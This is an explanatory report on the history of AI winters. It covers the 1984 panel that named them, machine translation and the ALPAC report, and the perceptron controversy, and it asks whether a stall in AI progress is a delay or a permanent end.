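# AI winters, and whether a stall in AI progress is a delay or an end

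## What an AI winter is, and what it would mean for progress to end

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI), and interest in it, fall sharply after it fails to meet high expectations. Most histories count two major winters since AI became a discipline at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Funding and interest eventually returned after both. The winters are therefore the usual precedent when people ask whether another stall in progress would only delay machines that far surpass people at intellectual work, or could mean that nobody ever builds them.

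### Money, attention and ability

Published definitions of an AI winter differ on whether it includes a slowdown in technical progress. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes winters as periods of disappointment, lost confidence and reduced funding. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) adds reduced progress. This second definition assumes that progress slowed in every winter, but whether it did should be checked case by case.

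This report distinguishes between money, attention and ability. Money means grants, contracts, investment and sales. Attention means press coverage, conference attendance and the number of students who want to enter the field. Ability means what the best systems can do. A stall concerns only ability. It is a period in which the measured abilities of the best systems stop improving, or improve far more slowly than before. Stalls and winters can each happen without the other.

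Speech recognition improved during the 1990s while attention to AI declined. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from a peak in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. In 1984, IBM had a program that could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, a commercial product, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, could produce usable transcriptions of continuous speech on a home computer. Cheaper processors and memory account for part of that gain. IBM did not regard its speech research as AI, so anyone who judged the health of the field only by work labelled AI would have missed that research.

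AI funding can also rise in one country while it falls in another. Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that South Korean funding grew steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. During the same period, American researchers found grants harder to get.

### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" goes back to a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the published text of that discussion. The field was booming at the time. Start-ups were selling expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. Japan was funding a "Fifth Generation" of computers, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had answered with a Strategic Computing Initiative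 that included self-driving vehicles.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened the panel by describing a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He then sketched a worst case, set five years ahead:

1. The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses as its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll".
2. The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, and the Japanese government immediately gets out of computing.
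3. Every start-up company fails.
4. Texas Instruments, the oil-services firm Schlumberger and all the other large companies lose interest.
5. A backlash makes it impossible to get money for anything connected with AI.
6. Researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

Only the first two items involve technical failure, in that projects do not deliver what their sponsors paid for. The later items concern money and reputation. The scenario could happen even if existing programs kept working and researchers still had ideas.

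McDermott said that "some" already called this condition the AI Winter, and that he thought neither the scenario nor a milder version of it was very likely. The name played on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared from the soot of a nuclear war. Somebody had asked McDermott whether "nuclear winter" meant a cut in funding for nuclear weapons. Haigh concludes that by the end of the decade events were following the scenario "just as described".

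The other speakers disagreed about the danger. Roger Schank, also of Yale, came closest to forecasting trouble. He said large companies were staffing new AI groups with people who had little training. When those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the DARPA staff who understood the research. Schank also feared that research could stall while money was plentiful. A DARPA representative had told him that the agency had more money than researchers to spend it on. Researchers were abandoning hard problems to join start-ups and do contract work, and if nobody stayed behind to do the science, Schank said, the field would enter its "dark ages". It would be rich and fashionable but no longer advancing, the reverse of speech recognition in the 1990s.

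John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built one of the best-known expert systems, doubted that disappointed people withdraw their support. He considered four false beliefs customers might hold: that AI programs can do almost anything, that a day's tutorial is enough to build one, that every project succeeds, and that a finished system never makes mistakes. He argued that in each case customers would become better informed and keep paying as long as some systems proved useful. An audience member objected that companies with barely trained AI groups did have high expectations and controlled a good deal of the money.

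Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, expected a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would hold and might well increase. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University foresaw an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink and become less fragile without bursting. The sixth item on McDermott's list had already begun. A man from a Fortune 50 company told the panel that his group was trying to drop the term "AI" to keep expectations down.

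Later accounts have muddled who said what. *AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, credits the term to Schank and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, says the same two men referred to a winter in the 1970s, citing Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI. Minsky was not on the panel. His name comes up only because Mitch Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, mentioned a seminar they had both attended. Minsky may have given a similar warning elsewhere, but the published discussion contains none from him. Other accounts attribute the warning to Schank and John McDermott, probably because two McDermotts took part, but John McDermott argued against it.

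Retellings have also changed the mechanism. The encyclopedia entry repeats Crevier's description of a domino effect that runs from cynicism among researchers to the mass media and then to funding bodies. But Schank told the audience in Austin that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant". Mitchell identifies the correct McDermott, but her shortened quotation leaves out Japan, and she does not mention that he considered the scenario unlikely. She also presents him as describing a recurring cycle, but in the published text he describes a single collapse. The talk of boom and bust came from a mathematician in the audience, who recalled how his field had gone from a shortage of PhDs in the early 1960s to a glut a few years later.

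### Dating the winters

The most common dates for the two AI winters are 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993, as in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *AI winter*. Some accounts extend the second winter to 2000. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh rejects the first winter because the research community kept growing through the 1970s, and he argues that the second was a slump of two decades. Part of his evidence for the long slump is a count of phrases in a large body of English text, which shows that by 2010 references to artificial intelligence were less than a third as frequent as at their peak and still falling.

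Pitkäranta and Hyvönen tried to measure how people usually draw this history. They collected 16 illustrations of AI's ups and downs from research papers, technical blogs and presentations, and graded the height of each curve from +10, the hottest summer, to −10, the coldest winter. Combined, the illustrations show the years from 1995 to 2010 as a winter. But on the most common dates, the second winter was over by 1993, so the two accounts disagree about whether a year such as 2005 was part of a winter.

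The grading has limits. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen stretched every drawing so that its highest point scored +10 and its lowest −10, so a mild dip in one drawing can score the same as a collapse in another. The drawings also show what their makers believed about the past, and budgets may have changed differently. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen think the common picture is unfair to those years. They point out that none of the 16 drawings shows an upturn for AI during the 2000s boom in research on the Semantic Web, a project to make web pages readable by reasoning programs.

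The dates probably vary largely because people measure different things. Conference attendance was lowest around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, while mentions in print were still declining in 2010. Someone looking only at speech recognition would find it hard to date a winter in the 1990s at all.

### Symbolic AI, neural networks and superintelligence

AI research has had two main approaches throughout its history, and they have often succeeded at different times. Symbolic AI, which dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s, represents facts as explicit symbols and reasons about them using rules written by programmers. A medical program, for example, might contain the rule that a certain combination of test results points to a certain infection. People can read and check such rules, but somebody has to write down everything the program needs, and human experts rely on a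 great deal of common sense that they never think to state. Expert systems, the commercial form of symbolic AI, often failed on cases their rules didn't cover.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. No person writes the rules the network follows, and they are hard to work out from the finished network. Deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, has driven most of the field's best-known advances since about 2010. Its success was not obvious in advance. In her 1983 textbook, which became one of the two leading texts on AI, Elaine Rich dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences because no attempt had met with any success.

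Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, because its skill is too narrow. Human-level AI is a lower threshold, a system that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a capable person. Researchers have aimed for human-level AI almost since the field began. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do.

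### Delay or permanent stop

Simon's deadline passed in 1980 without such a machine. This showed that his date was wrong, but left open whether the goal was out of reach. An "end" to AI progress can likewise mean a delay or a permanent stop. A stall short of superintelligence is a delay if people reach that goal later, whether after five years or two hundred, and a permanent stop if they never do. People living through a stall cannot observe which kind they are in, because the difference lies entirely in what happens afterwards. Reaching superintelligence would show that the stall was a delay, but waiting can never show that it is permanent, because a year without success rules out only arrival in that year.

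A member of the audience in Austin raised a version of this problem. He said that some technologies, such as dirigibles, had run into dead ends, while television and the telephone had taken twenty to forty years to get from the laboratory to commercial success. Ten years in, it would have been hard to tell the two groups apart. He also observed that a technology can carry on indefinitely at a low level, as lighter-than-air aircraft have. Progress in AI could likewise end permanently without anyone giving AI up. Useful systems could remain in service for centuries while superintelligence stayed out of reach.

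On this strict definition, the past winters are not yet proven delays on the way to superintelligence, because superintelligence does not yet exist. They did prove to be delays for goals that had once looked hopeless, such as usable speech recognition, which the field achieved after it recovered. The winters are evidence that AI can recover from a loss of money and confidence, which is a weaker claim than that it will reach superintelligence.

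The longer a stall lasts, the more likely it is to be permanent, but how much more likely depends on the assumed yearly chance of success, which the length of the stall can't establish. Suppose someone initially believes there is a 10 percent chance that a stall is permanent, and that otherwise the goal has a 5 percent chance of being reached in any given year. By the rules of probability, 20 years without success would raise the 10 percent to about 24, and 50 years would raise it to about 59. If the yearly chance were 1 percent instead, 50 years would raise it only to about 16. Calling a stall permanent therefore requires a reason beyond its length, such as a physical limit or a ban that never lapses, while calling it a delay requires grounds for thinking that people will keep trying and that the goal is within their reach.

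## Machine translation and the ALPAC report of 1966

The loss of US government funding for machine translation after 1966 is the earliest episode that histories of AI winters usually include. It came eight years before the usual starting date of the first winter and affected one application, not the whole field. Machine translation has since recovered, so we can ask how long the delay lasted and whether the people who called the goal unreachable were wrong.

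### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed the press in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, thinks machine translation has probably never had more widespread or influential publicity. An operator who knew no Russian punched sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions within seconds. The program had six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 entries, counting word stems and endings separately. Many of the sixty or so sentences were short statements about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes."

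Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. He forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" computers might well be translating in important areas of several languages. He also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for free translation with 20,000 words, which would be 80 times the vocabulary of the demonstration with only about 17 times the rules. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special-purpose translating machine within three to five years. Few reporters repeated one warning in IBM's press release, that even this small segment of two languages had needed two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile.

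### Dictionaries, rules and ambiguity

The simplest translation program looks up each word and prints an equivalent in the original order. It soon makes mistakes, because languages order words differently and most common words have several equivalents. Rule-based systems dealt with both problems by attaching codes to dictionary entries.

The Russian preposition *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". Its code in the Georgetown dictionary, 141, made the program look back for a word with the code 241, which selected "about", or 242, which selected "of". The word *nauka*, "science", had the code 242, so *nauka o* became "science of". Another pair of codes made the program reverse two words, turning *gyeneral mayor* into "major general".

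Such a rule works when a nearby word settles the meaning and somebody has already marked that word. The demonstration's designers knew every sentence in advance, but unrestricted text contained combinations that nobody had coded. *Language and Machines* (1966), the ALPAC committee's review of the field for the US government, includes four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. Two systems listed "onion/bow" among the plants, because the Russian word means both. An Air Force system translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", and a system derived from Georgetown's work translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets".

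Machine translations also had faults other than ambiguity. IBM counted the corrections that human editors made to four machine-translated articles. Wrong or unresolved meanings made up more than half of the corrections in two articles and 45 percent in a third, but only 16 percent in the fourth. In a separate count of 7,573 corrections by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, almost a fifth supplied a missing "a," "an" or "the," words that Russian does not have. Such an omission slows readers down but is less serious than a wrong meaning, which can mislead them.

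### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, was the first person to hold a research post in machine translation, at MIT in 1951. By the end of the decade he was the field's best-known critic. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that worldwide spending had grown from about ten thousand dollars in 1952 to three million in 1958. He thought much of this money was being spent on the wrong goal, which he called fully automatic, high quality translation. He meant output as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human editing.

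Bar-Hillel's main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). He imagines a story in which a child, Little John, is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." He assumes that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A translator into most languages has to choose between them, and any reader of English chooses the playpen at once.

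Readers can do this because they know roughly how big these things are. A toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Neither the dictionaries of the period nor the rules of grammar contained this fact about objects.

Looking at more of the surrounding text does not remove the difficulty. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had argued that examining enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would make its meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the words. A rule that picks the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right, but it fails on "The inkstand was in the pen", which has the same words.

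Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone should give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", since it would require a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. A person who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might draw the same inferences, but said that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so in the situations where a person would.

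In the appendix, Bar-Hillel ruled out the goal "for the foreseeable future", but in the main paper he claimed to have nearly demonstrated that it was unattainable "altogether". His argument supports only the weaker claim. The chair example shows that a list of stored facts cannot be enough, but the remaining step relies on nobody having had a good proposal in 1960, and someone could come up with one later.

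The example also proves only that a machine that misreads such sentences would sometimes need correcting, not that it would do worse than his standard, the average qualified translator. Those translators make mistakes too, as he acknowledged, and he admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his occurred. Some articles might contain none. A machine that misread a few such sentences could still match the human average if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere.

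### What ALPAC was asked and what it found

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had been paying for translation research for about a decade and wanted advice on what to support. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and lost confidence in it. Oettinger (1963) had already endorsed the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

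ALPAC judged most of the work as a practical investment, so its members first asked whether anyone needed it. They found no shortage of translators. One government service, the Joint Publications Research Service, had 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, which was small compared with its spending on most other activities for which it funded research.

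To compare quality, the committee member John Carroll, a psychologist at Harvard, had people rate sentences from six English translations of a Russian book, three by humans and three by machines. On a nine-point scale of intelligibility, raters who knew no Russian gave the human versions averages between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine versions averages between 4.73 and 5.72. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The best machine sentences scored higher than the worst human ones.

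The committee based its cost comparison mainly on Arthur D. Little's study of the Air Force's translation centre. The prices below are in mid-1960s dollars.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | ALPAC's rating of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on staff | about $40 | Good |
| Machine output corrected by an editor | about $36 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | about $33 | Fair to good |
| JPRS | $21.60 | Fair |
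| Uncorrected machine output | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |

Correcting the machine's output took up most of the time it saved. In one trial, 23 translators averaged 8.7 words a minute both when correcting machine output and when translating from scratch. The four fastest translators lost about a third of their speed when correcting, while the four slowest gained about as much.

Uncorrected output was cheap, but it took twice as long to read. ALPAC put a reader's time at $10 an hour and the extra reading time at 0.08 hours per 1,000 words, or 80 cents for each reader. The saving over JPRS, in dollars per 1,000 words with N readers, was therefore

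21.60 − 7.63 − 0.80 × N

and it disappeared at 18 readers. Since one agency sent out 175 copies of 90 percent of its translations, the committee concluded that raw machine output would waste money. This assumes that everyone who received a copy read it. Elsewhere in the same report, the committee worried about translations that nobody read. With few actual readers per document, the machine would have come out cheaper.

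The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was in "immediate prospect". It did not call the goal impossible. It recommended funding practical improvements, such as faster human translation, better glossaries and machine aids, and supporting computational linguistics as a science, whether or not it helped translators. Pierce later suggested that the government spend $2.5 to $3 million a year on that research, in a statement meant to prevent the report from ending it. The agencies had been spending about $2 million a year on machine translation and related work, so following all of this advice would have redirected the money without reducing the total.

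### How far the money fell

ALPAC put total government support for machine translation at $19.8 million, of which $11.9 million came from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks actual research in the United States received closer to $12 or $13 million. The $19.8 million also includes conferences, the committee's own costs, loosely related linguistics and probably much computer equipment.

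The committee's table also shows that the decline began before its report. Combined spending by the three armed services fell nearly 60 percent, from about $2.4 million in fiscal year 1964 to $1.0 million in 1965. Equipment purchases may have inflated the 1964 figure, and some officials may have been waiting for the committee's advice. But several projects had already closed, including those at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964.

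The table stops in 1965, so the later decline is easier to trace through the projects that survived. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and Texas until 1975. Hutchins concludes that the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years. He adds that people began to keep quiet about their interest in the subject, so the field lost attention as well as funding.

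Hutchins also faults the committee's method. The committee compared general systems, two of them still experimental, with polished sentences from a 1954 program built to translate only those sentences. It also considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian, leaving out commerce and every other language. Hutchins nonetheless agrees that the translations were poor and that the results did not justify the spending.

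### Statistical, neural and language-model translation

Some systems stayed in service throughout. The Air Force used its translator until 1970, then replaced it with SYSTRAN, another rule-based system. The method changed in the late 1980s, when IBM researchers applied the statistical approach the company had developed for speech recognition to translation. They used a computer to estimate how English and French correspond, based on millions of words from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in both languages.

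To translate a French sentence *f*, the program searched for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

The first term is the probability of *e* as a piece of English, estimated from which words tend to follow which. The second is the probability that *f* would be the French for *e*, estimated from the paired sentences. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The second term may allow either, but "the lawyer addressed the court" is much more probable English than "the avocado addressed the court", so the system can choose correctly without a hand-written rule. However, these early systems considered only a few words at a time and would have had no dependable way to tell a pen in an inkstand from an inkstand in a pen.

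Neural translation began replacing statistical systems in the mid-2010s, and Google started switching its public translation service to it in 2016. A neural network converts the whole source sentence into lists of numbers, then produces the translation piece by piece, giving more weight at each step to the source words most relevant to that piece. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced a network design called the transformer and tested it mainly on translation. Today's large language models use the same design, and much of their ability to translate comes from being trained to predict the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing.

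In 2024 and 2025, general-purpose language models ranked at or near the top for many language pairs in the human evaluations at the annual Conference on Machine Translation. They remain weaker in languages with little written text, and in 2026 organisations still pay people to check translations where a mistake would be expensive. Whether a system appears to equal human translators also depends on the test. Microsoft announced in 2018 that its system had matched them on Chinese news, but raters who later saw whole documents instead of single sentences preferred the human versions.

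### Was Bar-Hillel wrong?

Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to supply the machine with facts and methods of inference. Language models instead pick up usable regularities about sizes, places and purposes from text that people wrote for other reasons. His argument concerned only whether the translation would be correct, so it does not depend on whether philosophers would call this knowledge.

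New sentences of the same kind are now a fairer test than his own, because the text available for training includes so many discussions of his. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" into French, a translator has to know what "it" refers to, since the French words for "trophy" and "suitcase" differ in gender. Researchers assembled a set of such puzzles in the early 2010s, and by 2020 the best language models solved about nine in ten.

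Bar-Hillel (1959) listed "machines that will learn to translate" among the basic problems worth studying, and learning was the method that eventually worked. Yet a year later he claimed that no "imaginable" program could determine the meaning of "pen". He had no working example of such learning, but that did not justify so sweeping a claim.

Bar-Hillel also objected to programs that choose the most likely wording, because smooth, grammatical output gives readers few signs that something is wrong. His warning is more relevant now than in the 1960s, when systems produced text so broken that nobody could mistake it for a finished translation. Modern systems can make errors in fluent text, and a reader who does not know the original language may not notice them.

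The length of the delay depends on what one counts. Rough translation for government readers never stopped. Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years by Hutchins's estimate, or about twenty-five if one counts to the translation programme DARPA began in the early 1990s. Dostert had expected machine translation to take three to five years. Translation close to a professional's, for ordinary text in major languages, took fifty to sixty years from 1966, and it has yet to arrive for many other languages.

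Victor Yngve of MIT made the forecast that has held up best, in a letter to Pierce while the committee was at work. He agreed that machine translation without editing served no useful purpose at the time, but he was convinced that it would some day be feasible and economical. He said it required basic knowledge that nobody yet had, and that how soon that knowledge would come was "anybody's guess".

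## The perceptron and the long neglect of neural networks

In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, was developing a neural network he called the perceptron. Learning from examples, the method that eventually made machine translation work, first became famous through this research. By the late 1960s most American researchers had given up on neural networks, which did not regain a leading place in AI until 2012. The usual explanation is a 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines cannot do certain simple things. The proofs were correct but covered much less than many readers believed.

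### How the perceptron worked

A perceptron sorts patterns into classes. Rosenblatt's Mark I filled a room. It had a grid of 400 light sensors, which he called the retina. Fixed wires, connected largely at random, ran from the sensors to 512 "association units". Each unit switched on when it received enough signal from the few sensors wired to it. The association units fed eight response units, whose on-or-off states were the machine's answer. Only the connections to the response units could change. A small electric motor adjusted the strength, or weight, of each one.

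A response unit multiplies each incoming signal *v* by the weight *w* of its connection and adds up the results. It switches on (output 1) if the total exceeds a threshold θ, and otherwise stays off (output 0):

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ > θ

To train the machine, a person shows it a pattern whose class is known. If the answer is right, nothing changes. If a unit is off when it should be on, every weight that carried a signal goes up by a small amount η, and if the unit is on when it should be off, those weights go down by η. The change in each weight is η(*t* − *o*)*v*, where *t* is the correct output, *o* is the actual output, and *v* is the signal the weight carried.

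Suppose two inputs are on, their weights are 0.2 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, and the unit should be on. The total is 0.3, so the unit stays off. With η at 0.1, one correction raises the total to 0.5, which only equals the threshold, and a second raises it to 0.7, which turns the unit on. Correcting the weights for one pattern can make the answer to another wrong, so the trainer has to go through the whole set repeatedly.

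In 1960 Rosenblatt published a proof that if any setting of the weights classifies every pattern in the set correctly, this process will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Minsky later said that he had not believed the claim at first. He then began to wonder about the condition, because the theorem does not cover cases where no such setting exists.

### The claims of 1958

The Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt, presented the project to the press in Washington in July 1958. Nobody had yet built the Mark I, so an IBM 704 computer simulated a perceptron. The simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and got 97 of 100 trials right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt told the paper that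 later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He said one further step, which he admitted was difficult, would let a machine instantly translate speech from one language into another.

The demonstration fell far short of this. A perceptron treated two patterns as similar if they covered mostly the same points of the retina, so it could separate patterns on the left from patterns on the right without recognizing their shapes. If the experimenters had put squares and triangles of similar size at random positions, it could not have told them apart.

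Rosenblatt acknowledged this weakness in print the same year. In his 1962 book he listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train networks with more layers and how to separate a figure from its background. He also complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) uses such passages to argue that the familiar story of a man who oversold his machine leaves out important points. But some of the overselling was Rosenblatt's own. Although he was careful about the perceptron's limits in his technical work, he was much less careful about its prospects, and in 1959 he wrote that it was the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

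### A function that one unit cannot compute

The simplest example of what a threshold unit cannot do is a function called exclusive-or. It takes two inputs and should give 1 when exactly one of them is on. Suppose that a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could compute it. Each of the four possible inputs then imposes a condition:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
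| 0, 0 | 0 | θ ≥ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

Plotted on a plane, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square. A threshold unit divides the plane with a straight line and outputs 1 on one side of it. Exclusive-or requires two diagonally opposite corners to be on one side and the other two on the other, but no straight line separates them this way. The share of functions that a single unit can compute falls quickly as inputs are added, from 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs to only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four.

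Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit has a weight of 1 on each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 on each input, a weight of −2 on the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total reaching the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
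| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

All of this was already known in 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks, and he noted that networks with intermediate layers could compute any such function. But a person had to choose the weights, and Hawkins reported that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate units.

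### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the Bronx High School of Science together, and their arguments at conferences around 1960 drew crowds. In about 1963 Minsky and Papert, a South African mathematician who had just arrived at MIT, set out to establish what perceptrons could and could not do. Papert wrote in 1988 that "some hostility" lay behind the work, because he and Minsky thought money and effort were being wasted on misleading applications.

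Minsky and Papert's theorems go beyond exclusive-or, which a full perceptron can compute for two points of its retina if one association unit is connected to both. They therefore asked how many points a single association unit must be connected to for a given task, and called this number the order of the perceptron. One task was parity, deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even, which for two points is the same as exclusive-or. They proved that parity requires at least one association unit connected to every point of the retina. On the Mark I, that would have meant 400 connections to one unit, but the machine allowed at most 40.

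Another task was connectedness, deciding whether all the active points belong to one figure. Here the required order grows without limit as the retina gets larger. Minsky and Papert also gave a short proof for perceptrons in which each association unit sees only a small circular patch. The proof uses figures made of three long horizontal bars, one above the other. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. The figure is connected if one link goes up and the other goes down, but if both go the same way, one bar is left separate.

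No association unit can see both ends. Moving the left link from top to bottom therefore changes the total reaching the response unit by some amount *a*, whatever is happening on the right, and moving the right link changes it by some amount *b*. Let *s* be the total when both links go up. For the right answers, the perceptron needs

s ≤ θ, s + a > θ, s + b > θ, and s + a + b ≤ θ.

The first two conditions imply that *a* is positive, so adding it to the left side of the third gives s + a + b > θ, which contradicts the fourth. This is the same argument as for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

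An ordinary computer program can easily tell whether a drawing is connected. It finds one connected piece, erases it and checks whether anything remains. Minsky and Papert made much of this contrast with the perceptron. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the book's own cover showed two mazelike patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. His reply has some force if a perceptron is meant as a model of human vision, but it does not help someone who wants a general-purpose machine.

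The book had no comparable theorem about networks with several trainable layers, which most of Rosenblatt's allies regarded as the real goal. Minsky and Papert instead offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem" for such networks.

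The 1969 theorems still hold, and faster computers and more training data cannot overcome the limits they prove. But they apply only to machines with one layer of adjustable weights and association units that take input from a limited part of the picture. The network with a hidden unit does not contradict the exclusive-or theorem, which does not cover networks of that kind. A mathematical proof can permanently limit one design, but to close off the whole field it would have to cover every design that anyone might build.

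Many readers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Papert (1988) mocked the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, and objected to his role in it. He also wrote that AI researchers had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", although more than half of it contained findings in the perceptron's favour. Minsky had sounded prouder in 1981, before the revival, when he told a journalist that several thousand papers had appeared on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

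### Whether the book caused the decline

Two of the three main American groups had left the subject before the book came out, which counts against Minsky's boast. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had developed its own trainable unit, the adaline, and a learning rule for it. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with several adaptive layers but never succeeded. Around 1965 he turned to antennas and signal filters, where the same rule worked very well. Engineers later used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines and to make modems faster. Widrow's group also changed what "adaline" stood for, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element", after neurons had gone out of fashion.

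The group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute gave up on neural networks at about the same time. Its money was running out, and it too had failed to train more than one layer. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it the programming language Lisp, then built Shakey, a mobile robot based on symbolic AI.

Rosenblatt continued his work until he died in a sailing accident in 1971, but he could not raise the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, said Rosenblatt had this problem well before *Perceptrons* appeared. Denicoff's office could offer forty or fifty thousand dollars, while DARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions but preferred symbolic AI.

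Minsky and Papert could still have influenced the field, because their arguments circulated for years before publication. Minsky had criticised perceptrons in a widely read 1961 paper and in his public debates with Rosenblatt. Former network researchers confirmed to Olazaran that the criticism had affected the field by the mid-1960s.

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the rise of symbolic AI, which by then controlled much of the money and prestige, led people to believe the book had shown further progress to be impossible. In his thesis, Olazaran goes further and finds nothing "intrinsically compelling" in the critique. That is fair to the conjecture about multilayer networks, which had no proof behind it, but less fair to the theorems. The importance of parity was debatable, but the book had proved that a perceptron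 of limited order could not compute it.

His own interviews also point to a technical cause. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group had good reason to want multilayer networks to succeed, and they say they stopped because they could not train them. They were recalling this in 1989, more than twenty years later, but Hawkins's 1961 review describes the same obstacle.

*Perceptrons* probably did more to prolong the decline than to start it. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook, the most widely adopted of its time, never mentioned neural networks, even though Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Students who learned AI from such books had little reason to suspect that whether neural networks could work was still an open question.

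### Backpropagation

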